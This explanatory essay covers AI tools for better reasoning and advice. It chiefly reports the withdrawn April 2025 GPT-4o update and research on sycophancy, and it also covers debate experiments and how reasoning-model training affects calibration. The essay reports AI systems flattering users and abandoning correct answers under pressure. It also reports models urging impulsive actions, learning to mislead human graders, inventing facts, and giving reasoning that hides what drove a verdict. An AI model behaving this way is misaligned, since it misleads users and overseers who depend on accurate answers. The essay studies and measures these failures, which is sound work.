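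A guardian angel for email, for instance, would read the draft, the recipient's name and the user's calendar, and keep this information on the user's device where possible. Classifiers would look for common mistakes, such as a breach of privacy, and for signs that the writer was tired or angry. The software would do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning, depending on how serious the problem was.

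A deep briefing is the closest of the five to a primary advisor. The system would talk to the user, read relevant documents, study similar past situations and the interests of the people involved, and then write a brief that gives a confidence level for each point. The user could expand any section or rerun the analysis with different assumptions. Forethought wants the user to make the decision, partly because handing all decisions to AI could gradually leave people with no control. A user who reads only the recommendation at the top would lose much of that protection.

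Better models made these designs more feasible but weakened the case for building them as separate products. By 2026 Forethought considered no part of a guardian angel obviously out of reach, though reliability, access to the user's information and perhaps cost remained problems. Meanwhile, chatbots were already doing some of the same jobs and getting better at them. Forethought conceded that dedicated tools might turn out to be no better than chatbots, in which case the best strategy would be to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

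Forethought observed that language models easily give standard advice for standard situations, but do worse the more the right answer depends on the details. People ask ChatGPT for advice adapted to them more often than for anything else.

### Should the general assistants be the main target?

Forethought's concession points to a broader argument:

1. Most people will take their questions to general assistants.
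2. The answers will shape what they believe.
3. The companies that make the assistants can change the answers.
4. Improving the assistants will therefore do more good than building specialised tools.

The claim that most people will ask AI for advice is still a forecast. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 700 million ChatGPT users are around 10% of the world's adults, and on the same basis 1.2 billion is about 17%. Users are also unusually young, with people under 26 sending nearly half of all adults' messages. But existing users have broadened what they ask about, and OpenAI said in 2026 that use of ChatGPT's search feature had nearly tripled in a year. Specialised tools such as Elicit have far fewer users, and Forethought expects that many people won't care enough to seek out an angel-on-the-shoulder. Even if general assistants never reach a majority of adults, they may still reach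 far more of them than any dedicated tool.

People may not change their minds when they hear an answer. As Shulman noted, audiences with a choice of media tend to prefer what affirms their prejudices, and a company could sell an assistant that affirms them too. However, people have no settled opinion on much of what they ask. Someone who wants to know what a tax change would cost them may accept the assistant's figure, whatever their politics. Shulman also thought that if even 5% of voters took honest forecasts seriously and switched parties because of them, politicians would have to compete for their votes.

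An influential assistant helps only if it moves people towards the truth. Finnveden cited one encouraging test in which models at the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. More persuasive models might not keep that advantage.

Companies can change their assistants' answers, but making them more accurate is harder, and a company may not want to. Shulman's example was a user who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI. Commercial incentives help with plain errors, because invented facts make an assistant less useful to paying customers, but they help much less where customers can't detect the error. For such cases Shulman looked to outside watchdogs, which have fewer resources than a company but are independent of it. If watchdogs published honesty scores, companies would have a reason to improve theirs. This would help only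 with the kinds of honesty that an outsider can score, and a few companies would still have a great deal of influence over what people believe.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow for everyone who might work on the problem. OpenAI already has strong reasons to improve ChatGPT, so a small outside team may add little. The team might instead follow Finnveden's principle of working on what industry neglects, and build a tool that surveys users a week later on whether its advice was good. If that worked, competition might push chatbot makers to copy it, which Forethought lists as one reason to build dedicated tools.

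The argument is also based on how many people AI advises, without regard to how much their decisions matter. Finnveden cared most about advice to AI companies and governments, because they would make the critical decisions about advanced AI. A minister deciding whether to allow a dangerous system needs long-range forecasts and an assistant that can handle secret documents, and a better ChatGPT for the public may provide neither. Finnveden suspected that developers should refine such services outside government first, where there is less friction, and offer them to officials once they worked well. He held this view weakly and said he would welcome an attempt to start in government by anyone who knew it well enough.

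## Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. A sycophantic model gives less accurate answers in order to match what the user believes or wants to hear. This is especially serious in an assistant that people consult on many subjects, because the people who most need correcting are the least likely to notice when the assistant fails to correct them.

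### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy differs from ordinary factual error because it depends on the user. An assistant that gives everyone the same wrong boiling point for alcohol is simply mistaken. If a user adds "I think it's 68°C" and the assistant agrees, it may be deferring to the user, or it might have given that answer anyway. Repeating the question with and without the guess would show whether the guess changed the answer.

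An assistant can politely soften a correction without removing it. A hard case is a short-story review that opens with three paragraphs of praise and mentions the fatal flaw in half a sentence near the end. Every statement in the review may be true, but the writer may still conclude that the story is ready to publish.

Legitimate personalisation fits advice to someone's circumstances and values. Suppose a user with high blood pressure says she dislikes taking medication. An assistant can reasonably start with diet and exercise, but it would be sycophantic to tell her they will be enough when they probably won't. If it mentions medication only briefly, people could disagree about whether it has respected her wishes or hidden something she needs to know.

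Sycophancy can arise in training without anyone intending it, whereas deliberate manipulation requires someone who wants the user to believe something for their own ends. A company that finds that flattery keeps its subscribers and chooses to leave it in falls somewhere between the two.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader notion, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, a user might say "I think I did something wrong" and the model might reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's statement but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Social sycophancy is harder to measure because there is often no agreed answer about who behaved badly.

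### How training on approval produces it

ChatGPT's original training rewarded replies that a second model predicted people would prefer. If people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, training will reward agreement too. A simple model shows when this becomes a problem. Let *w* be the weight that training puts on approval, between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × approval

A user asks whether his novel is ready for publishers, and it isn't. Each answer's total score gives approval a weight of *w* and accuracy a weight of 1 − *w*. The true answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, for a total of 1 − 0.8*w*. A false "yes", accompanied by some accurate remarks about the prose, scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for approval, for a total of 0.4 + 0.6*w*. The false answer scores higher when *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The true answer leads by 0.68 to 0.64 when *w* is 0.40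 but trails by 0.64 to 0.67 when *w* is 0.45, so a small change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours.

The threshold is lower when the people or software judging accuracy can't recognise the mistake. If they gave the false answer 0.8 for accuracy instead of 0.4, it would win at any weight above 0.2. Sycophancy should therefore be hardest to train away on subjects where answers are difficult to check.

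Researchers were already testing for sycophancy in 2022, when Perez and colleagues used language models to write questions in which a user states a view about philosophy, politics or language-processing research and then asks the model for its own. The tests measure how often the model's answer matches the user's view. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found less sycophancy on political questions than on the other two subjects.

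Sharma and colleagues followed in 2023 by testing how models respond when a user pushes back or has a stake in the answer. The models abandoned correct answers when challenged and gave more favourable feedback on work that users said was their own. In human preference data, people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful. This supports the first step of the mechanism, that human approval partly rewards agreement.

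Later work suggests that a model can agree with a user's wrong belief even when it has learned the right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a 2025 study of seven model families by Wang and colleagues. Adding a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues traced this to late stages of the models' internal processing, where the user's view overrode facts the models had learned.

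### The April 2025 update

OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a modest increase in approval's weight is enough to make the false answer score higher. But OpenAI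 called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a separate test of each change, so outsiders can't confirm which one was responsible.

OpenAI's checks before release failed in different ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily mistake successful flattery for improvement.
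- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because its metrics were favourable, despite testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI considered a risk to mental health. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

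OpenAI first promised, among other things, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model explicitly against sycophancy and let users choose from several default personalities. In its second account, it promised to change how it approved releases. It would add sycophancy tests, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It would also announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

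The promise to block a launch addresses the failure most directly, because it would let the testers' judgement outweigh users' approval. Offering a choice of personalities could worsen sycophancy if people pick the one that agrees with them.

### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only those where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit users have their own norms, but the result also held with judgements from paid online workers.

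In a further experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The AI either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who spoke to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, and their rating of how likely they were to use it again was 13% higher.

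Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. In versions of the experiment that used imagined conflicts, making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change these judgements. Telling people whether the advice came from a human or an AI also made no significant difference, though they trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI.

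These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with an impartial one. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different outcomes, so their findings don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that the effect is smaller when sycophancy is compared with a balanced reply.

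Reliance on AI takes longer to study. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used none. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. Those with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, around a fifth of a standard deviation. They are evidence of a shift in whom people want to ask, but fall well short of showing that people can no longer do without the AI.

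Sycophancy can also mislead people without a single false statement. Batista and Griffiths give a mathematical argument for this. A user starts with some evidence and picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it seems. If the AI then supplies examples that fit this hypothesis, they are just the examples the user's existing beliefs would predict. Averaged over many such users, beliefs stay where they were:

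average of *p*(hypothesis | old and new evidence) = *p*(hypothesis | old evidence)

Each person still becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis they picked. This happens even to a perfectly rational reasoner who wrongly assumes the examples are a fair sample.

Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two", when it is really "any three even numbers". Among even numbers up to 100, 125,000 sequences follow the real rule, and only 48 of those fit the guess. If the AI then offers 8, 10, 12, the user reasonably takes it as strong support for the guess, because a sequence picked at random under the real rule would very rarely fit. But the AI chose the sequence because it fitted the guess, so it isn't evidence that the guess is right.

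Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play this game with GPT-5.1. Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the AI showed random even numbers, against 5.9% when it chose the examples with no special instructions. The rate was 11.8% when the AI was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. Agreement may not explain the poor choice, because a model might offer 8, 10, 12 simply as the obvious continuation of the pattern.

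Sycophancy can also waste people's time in practical tasks. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that echoed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, followed unhelpful advice more often and ended up with worse programs. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots. The sample was small, and unlike an ordinary assistant, both chatbots had help from a hidden model that had access to the solutions and identified participants' misconceptions.

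*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Their attitudes changed because the chatbots selected facts from one side, whereas they enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. If this holds, a developer might be able to keep the warm tone and still present both sides.

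### Scores for a 2026 model

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with different standing instructions. They told the objective version to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, told the hard-sycophantic version to put agreement first, and gave the baseline neither instruction.

| Measure | Objective | Baseline | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's view on language-processing research (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
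| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated pressure to change it | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly, with no user opinion | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

The baseline was markedly sycophantic more than a year after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The general-knowledge scores barely differ, so the objective version did better under pressure without knowing more. A paragraph of instructions recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, these results come from one small model, and GPT-4o graded the answers in some of the tests, so they are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

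When 200 people discussed policy questions with the different versions, they rated the objective one lower than the baseline on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the model disagreeing with them or the way it expressed disagreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs identical instructions about tone, but 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A better tone alone probably won't close the gap between what is accurate and what users approve of.

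The benefits of the objective version were also hard to detect. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they spoke to, though with only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. In a separate study, 198 people used the different versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were of similar quality, but accurate criticism has few chances to help with such a simple task.

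### Epistemic virtue evals and a flip test

If users' approval doesn't reliably reveal sycophancy, someone has to measure it separately. In December 2025 Forethought proposed "epistemic virtue evals", public tests that would score AI systems on qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to sycophancy. One test would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and penalise any wording that could be read as false. The organisers would publish regular rankings that journalists could easily use.

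Sycophancy can be measured with a flip test, which changes only what the user seems to want and checks whether the answer changes with it. A test of optimism about business plans might work like this:

1. Take a written plan for a café and ask the model for the probability that the café will still be open in three years.
2. In one version of the prompt, the user says "I wrote this plan and I'm excited about it." In the other, the user says "My rival wrote this plan and I expect it to fail."
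3. Run each version many times in fresh conversations, so that random variation averages out. Suppose the averages are 70% and 40%.
4. Subtract one from the other. The model's estimate has moved by 30 percentage points to suit the user, although the plan is identical.
5. Ask again without saying who wrote the plan. If the answer is 45%, the model inflates its estimate for a hopeful author by 25 points and lowers it for a hostile rival by only 5.

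One café plan is weak evidence, so a benchmark would repeat this with many plans. Naveed and Fain ran a similar test, keeping the pieces of work the same and changing what the user said about them. Leaving out ties, GPT-5.4-mini's baseline gave more positive feedback 94.7% of the time after the user said they really liked the work, and 2.2% of the time after the user said they really disliked it. Naveed and Fain also described personal conflicts from each side. In about a quarter of 1,591 cases, the baseline told both people that they weren't in the wrong.

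A flip test measures consistency, so a model that gives every café a 90% chance would pass. Forethought's suite would catch this with a separate calibration test that compares stated probabilities with what happened. Sometimes an answer should also change with the user's opinion. If the user is an accountant who has watched fifty cafés fail, their pessimism is evidence. The test should use opinions that carry no information about the answer, or work out how much a reasonable reader would change their estimate.

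Forethought expected the evals to give developers something to train towards, expose systems built to hold attention, and help people choose between systems. The experiments cast doubt on whether the evals would help people choose, since many people prefer the sycophantic system when they try it. Forethought conceded that most people would never look at the rankings and intended them for journalists and other influential readers. Publicity might still influence a company that cares about its reputation. Forethought suggested changing the tests from time to time to stop developers from training models merely to pass them.

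### Was the episode a turning point?

Comparing proposals from before and after April 2025 gives mixed results. Forethought's January 2024 list of project ideas did not include, among its risks, models that agree with people because their training rewarded approval. Its remedies mainly targeted persuasion, and included laws against harmful persuasion and AI that could recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false.

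Finnveden's August 2024 essay came closer, eight months before the GPT-4o update. He proposed checking whether a model contradicts itself between audiences, which would catch a model that tells each user what they want to hear. He also proposed paired questions about developers, which were a rudimentary flip test. Forethought's December 2025 proposal included sycophancy among the qualities to score and applied the same method to the user's own views. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues went further and suggested that regulators require sycophancy audits before release.

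The worry is older than any of these proposals. Sharma and colleagues described the mechanism in 2023, and OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argued that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update and that the update made this much worse. It relied on press anecdotes, and its author wanted to know how often ChatGPT reinforced delusions.

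A New York Times article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling" also drew attention to sycophancy in 2025, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject was a response to it. Sycophancy would have become more pressing anyway, because people were bringing more personal problems to ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it had seen less of this a year earlier, and that such advice had not been a primary focus.

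The episode looks most like a turning point inside OpenAI, which had no sycophancy test for releases beforehand and promised one afterwards. Among people working on AI for epistemics, it probably made an existing concern more pressing and gave them a public example of a company making a mistake by relying on user approval. It did not come from a gain in capability, since OpenAI ended it by restoring an earlier version of the same model. Better models have mattered more for measuring sycophancy. Naveed and Fain used GPT-4o to judge replies to more than 8,000 prompts for each version of their assistant, which would be slow and expensive with human graders.

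## Machines as judges of arguments

Several proposals need a machine that can judge whether the case for a new policy holds up. This is harder than grading replies for flattery, which a language model can do because its makers have told it what flattery looks like. Argument evaluation means judging whether an argument's premises are true and whether they support its conclusion. Many policy arguments conclude with recommendations, and J. Anthony Blair points out in *Judging Arguments* that these are sensible or ill-advised rather than true or false.

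Fact-checking tests whether an argument's premises are true, but not whether they support its conclusion. Proof-checking tests only that support, and software can do it mechanically if someone has written out every step in a formal language. Predicting what will persuade readers doesn't test the premises or the support.

Suppose a town opened a bus lane in the week its schools broke up for summer. Buses on that route became six minutes quicker, and so did buses on routes without a lane. Four people write to the council:

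| | Clumsy prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | "6 mins quicker with the lane but same on routes with no lane. So can't say the lane did it." | "Journeys fell by six minutes on the new lane's route, and by as much on routes without one. The figures give no reason to credit the lane." |
| **Unsound** | "Lane opened, buses 6 mins quicker, so the lane did it." | "Within weeks of the lane opening, passengers were saving six minutes a journey. We owe every minute of that to the lane." |

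A fact-checker would find that all four letters report the journey times correctly. A good judge of arguments would prefer the top letter in each column, while someone predicting which letter will sway the council might well pick the polished one at the bottom. The bottom letters are flawed because of something their writers left out, so a judge who reads only the letters can't find the flaw.

### Experiments with human and machine judges

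Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument together when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Participants then saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

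Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, of which 24 supported true claims. People who saw only the main claim performed at chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true ones.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought saw the data before choosing how to combine different people's estimates of a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. The best settings came close to letting the most sceptical participant decide. With the median estimate and a 75% threshold, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for a program that always answered "false".

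The failures resembled the bus-lane letters. In one case, the first expert argued that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. Ought studied nine false claims that had passed under one setting and concluded that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. It proposed letting the second expert object in their own words.

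In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the format with people in every role. Fourteen professional writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction, and picked supporting extracts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story to choose between two answers. The workers did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments.

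*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, tested whether the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. It added rebuttals, kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. After the rebuttals, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

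Two years later the results looked much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), language models debated with access to information that the judges lacked. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% unaided. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% unaided. Much of the contrast with the earlier studies is probably because Parrish and colleagues let their judges look at the story, so the judges already did fairly well and arguments could improve their accuracy less.

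Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Someone asking a chatbot about a policy is in the same position as the judge in consultancy, with one fluent adviser and nobody to contradict it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), was less encouraging. They used weak models as judges and varied the task, the format and the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They would have considered a significant gain over judges who answered without the source article strong evidence for debate, but they didn't find one. They stayed optimistic, partly because they found some evidence that judges grew more accurate as the debaters became more capable. Debate was also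 less likely than consultancy to reinforce a wrong answer when the AI could choose which side to argue.

Training models specifically to win debates allows a closer look at why the format helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports how often a judge was right in four formats:

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
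| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate had a nine-point advantage over a single consultant. Reading two opposing cases together accounted for nearly all of that advantage on easy questions and 5.3 points of it on hard ones. Judges were also about as accurate after one round of debate as after two, so long exchanges may add little. An easy way to apply these findings when designing an advisor is to make it present the best case for the other side.

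Nearly all these experiments used questions whose answers were in an available text, because researchers needed such questions to score the judges. A question such as whether a town should build a bus lane has no agreed answer to score against, and a judge who does well on questions about short stories might do badly on it.

### What training on checkable answers changed

Reasoning models revived the hope that a machine could judge arguments by itself. Developers train them largely with what they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

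1. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code that the model wrote.
3. An algorithm makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely in future, and the model moves on to new problems.

According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, researchers had explored the main ideas before o1 made them famous. Base models first had to become good enough to reach some right answers, because otherwise the algorithm had nothing to reinforce.

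Assessing an argument requires some of the habits that o1 learned this way, such as noticing mistakes. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks such skills may carry over to questions nobody can check. He argues that evolution never selected for being right about the nature of time, yet it produced a general ability to reason that people now use for philosophy. He rates current models' philosophical answers above most undergraduates' and below doctoral students'. He sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

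The same training can also teach bad habits for contested questions. As *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* explains, the checking program typically gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model that is only 10% sure still expects 0.1 from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance. Taking away *c* points for a wrong answer changes this. A guess then pays only when

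*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

where *p* is the chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The essay connects unpenalised guessing with a result for o3, o1's successor, which made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people. The rate for o1 was 16%.

This training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. Some open models trained this way solved more mathematics and coding problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had many. Other researchers dispute this, reporting that longer training does let models solve new problems. Any narrowing would matter more for thinking up an unusual objection than for checking whether a familiar one succeeds.

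Direct tests of moral and philosophical reasoning are still at an early stage. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues observe in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) that most tests of AI moral reasoning check whether a model's verdicts match human attitudes. A model could pass such tests by repeating what people usually say. Their own small benchmark gives a model a moral principle and requires it to identify what matters in a situation, reach a verdict and set out the steps in between. They ran it on twelve leading models and call the evaluation preliminary.

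*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes testing models with questions that contain false assumptions. One asks why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, when he didn't. Another asks which moral theory is correct, as though philosophers had settled the matter. Trained philosophers would grade whether the model identified the false assumption, considered alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. The essay also suggests running these tests on versions of one model saved at different stages of training, to show whether practice on problems with checkable answers helps or harms performance.

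Graders who mark a model's reasoning assume that it led to the verdict. A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. To test this with the bus-lane letters, someone could give a model the polished unsound letter twice, mentioning the second time that a famous economist wrote it. If the verdict changes from "unsound" to "sound" but the written reasoning discusses only journey times, the reasoning has left out the cause of the change. This extends a flip test by checking the explanation as well as the answer.

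Rewarding final answers does not directly make reasoning faithful, because an answer earns the same score whether or not the stated steps produced it. Models are open to influences that have no place in an argument. In experiments on sycophancy by Wang and colleagues, a user's stated belief often overrode facts that the model had learned. A reader who sees only the model's stated reasons can't tell whether something similar has happened. Ought had limited the information available to each step partly to prevent this.

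### Marking rhetoric sentence by sentence

Forethought's December 2025 design sketches include "rhetoric highlighting", a product built on argument evaluation. It would underline sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a work they cite, wherever people read or write. Authors could use it to catch faulty reasoning in their own drafts. Different colours would mark different kinds of manipulation, and a user could hover over a sentence for a one-line explanation, click for the evidence, or switch off a category.

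The software would first split a text into its stated and implied claims, then fetch the relevant passages from cited works along with other background. Classifiers would check for problems such as fallacies, selective quotation, buried assumptions and misused statistics. A final stage would rate the severity of each problem and select which ones to show, so that readers didn't get too many warnings.

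Forethought worked out what an always-on version would cost. Someone who takes two minutes over a page reads 30 pages an hour. With 20 sentences to a page and five calls to a language model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge) per call, the total is

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens an hour.

At late-2025 prices, this came to at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought considered 1,000 tokens a call probably excessive, but still concluded that most people could not afford to run the tool on everything they read. The cost per person falls when readers share the result. If marking up an hour's worth of newspaper articles costs $100 and 10,000 people read them, the cost is one cent per reader. Forethought therefore expected the tool to be worthwhile first for texts with many readers or high stakes,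 and suggested journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff as early users.

Mistakes may limit the tool more than cost does. If 30 of the 600 sentences in an hour's reading were misleading, and the software caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 27 sentences correctly and about 28 wrongly. About half its flags would be wrong. Showing only the clearest cases would reduce false flags, but the software would miss more misleading sentences.

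The categories also differ in difficulty. One of Forethought's suggested first products is a button that checks whether an author has described a cited paper accurately. This is close to fact-checking, and a reader can settle it by comparing two passages. Emotional language is easy to spot but is weak evidence of a bad argument, because a sound argument for evacuating a town may be full of it. The software would probably underline the polished letter about the bus lane for exaggeration. The letter's main flaw is that it omits a comparison with other routes, which the software would detect only if its background search found figures for those routes and it identified why they mattered.

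### When nobody can check the judge

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for several years that AI could turn out especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. The commenter on Forethought's article who couldn't get a trustworthy assessment of an unfamiliar paper makes a similar case. Five or ten years ago, the commenter wrote, it was reasonable to hope that a model that reasoned like a person could reach any level of ability by reasoning more. By 2026 the commenter saw little sign of this outside fields such as mathematics and coding.

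The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Training improves a model fastest where something can score its answers quickly and cheaply.
2. Mathematics and code provide such scores, whereas philosophy, long-term strategy and much of social science don't.
3. Human approval is available on every subject, so models can learn to be convincing about all of them.
4. Models will therefore get better at making weak arguments look strong faster than they get better at recognising weak arguments.

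Business incentives strengthen the first two steps. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the AI industry, which once set itself apart by pursuing general intelligence, has converged on coding and AI research.

The third step has some support from work on sycophancy, but one prominent piece of evidence for it is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people without making them more correct. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined one of the study's set-ups, which used questions about stories. The reward model scored arguments without seeing the story, and in about 86–88% of cases the model being trained saw too little of the story to work out the answer. That model had little chance to learn to answer correctly,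 so it is unsurprising that it learned to persuade instead.

These flaws make the study a poor guide to ordinary training, where developers would try to avoid both. They also make it reasonably representative of training on questions such as which moral theory is correct, where neither the model nor the grader can look up the answer.

The reader who replied that models were getting better at monitoring their own reasoning added that people were pursuing several ways to close the remaining gap. Another comment on the article doesn't address this argument but bears on how much the weakness matters. The commenter thought that helping a society reason mostly consists of checking where claims came from, tracing what depends on what, and gathering the best arguments on each side. On this view, AI helps mainly by making such clerical work abundant, and less by having insights of its own. The commenter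 also suggested that getting people to care about accuracy may be most of the overall task.

If so, a model that is poor at philosophy could still help a great deal with a dispute that depends on evidence, such as the one about the bus lane. This does little to address Dai's worry, which is about choices where people still disagree once the evidence is in. The commenter who had found AI unhelpful outside mathematics and code had one remaining hope, that current methods would stall there and developers would have to find an approach that also worked where feedback is scarce.

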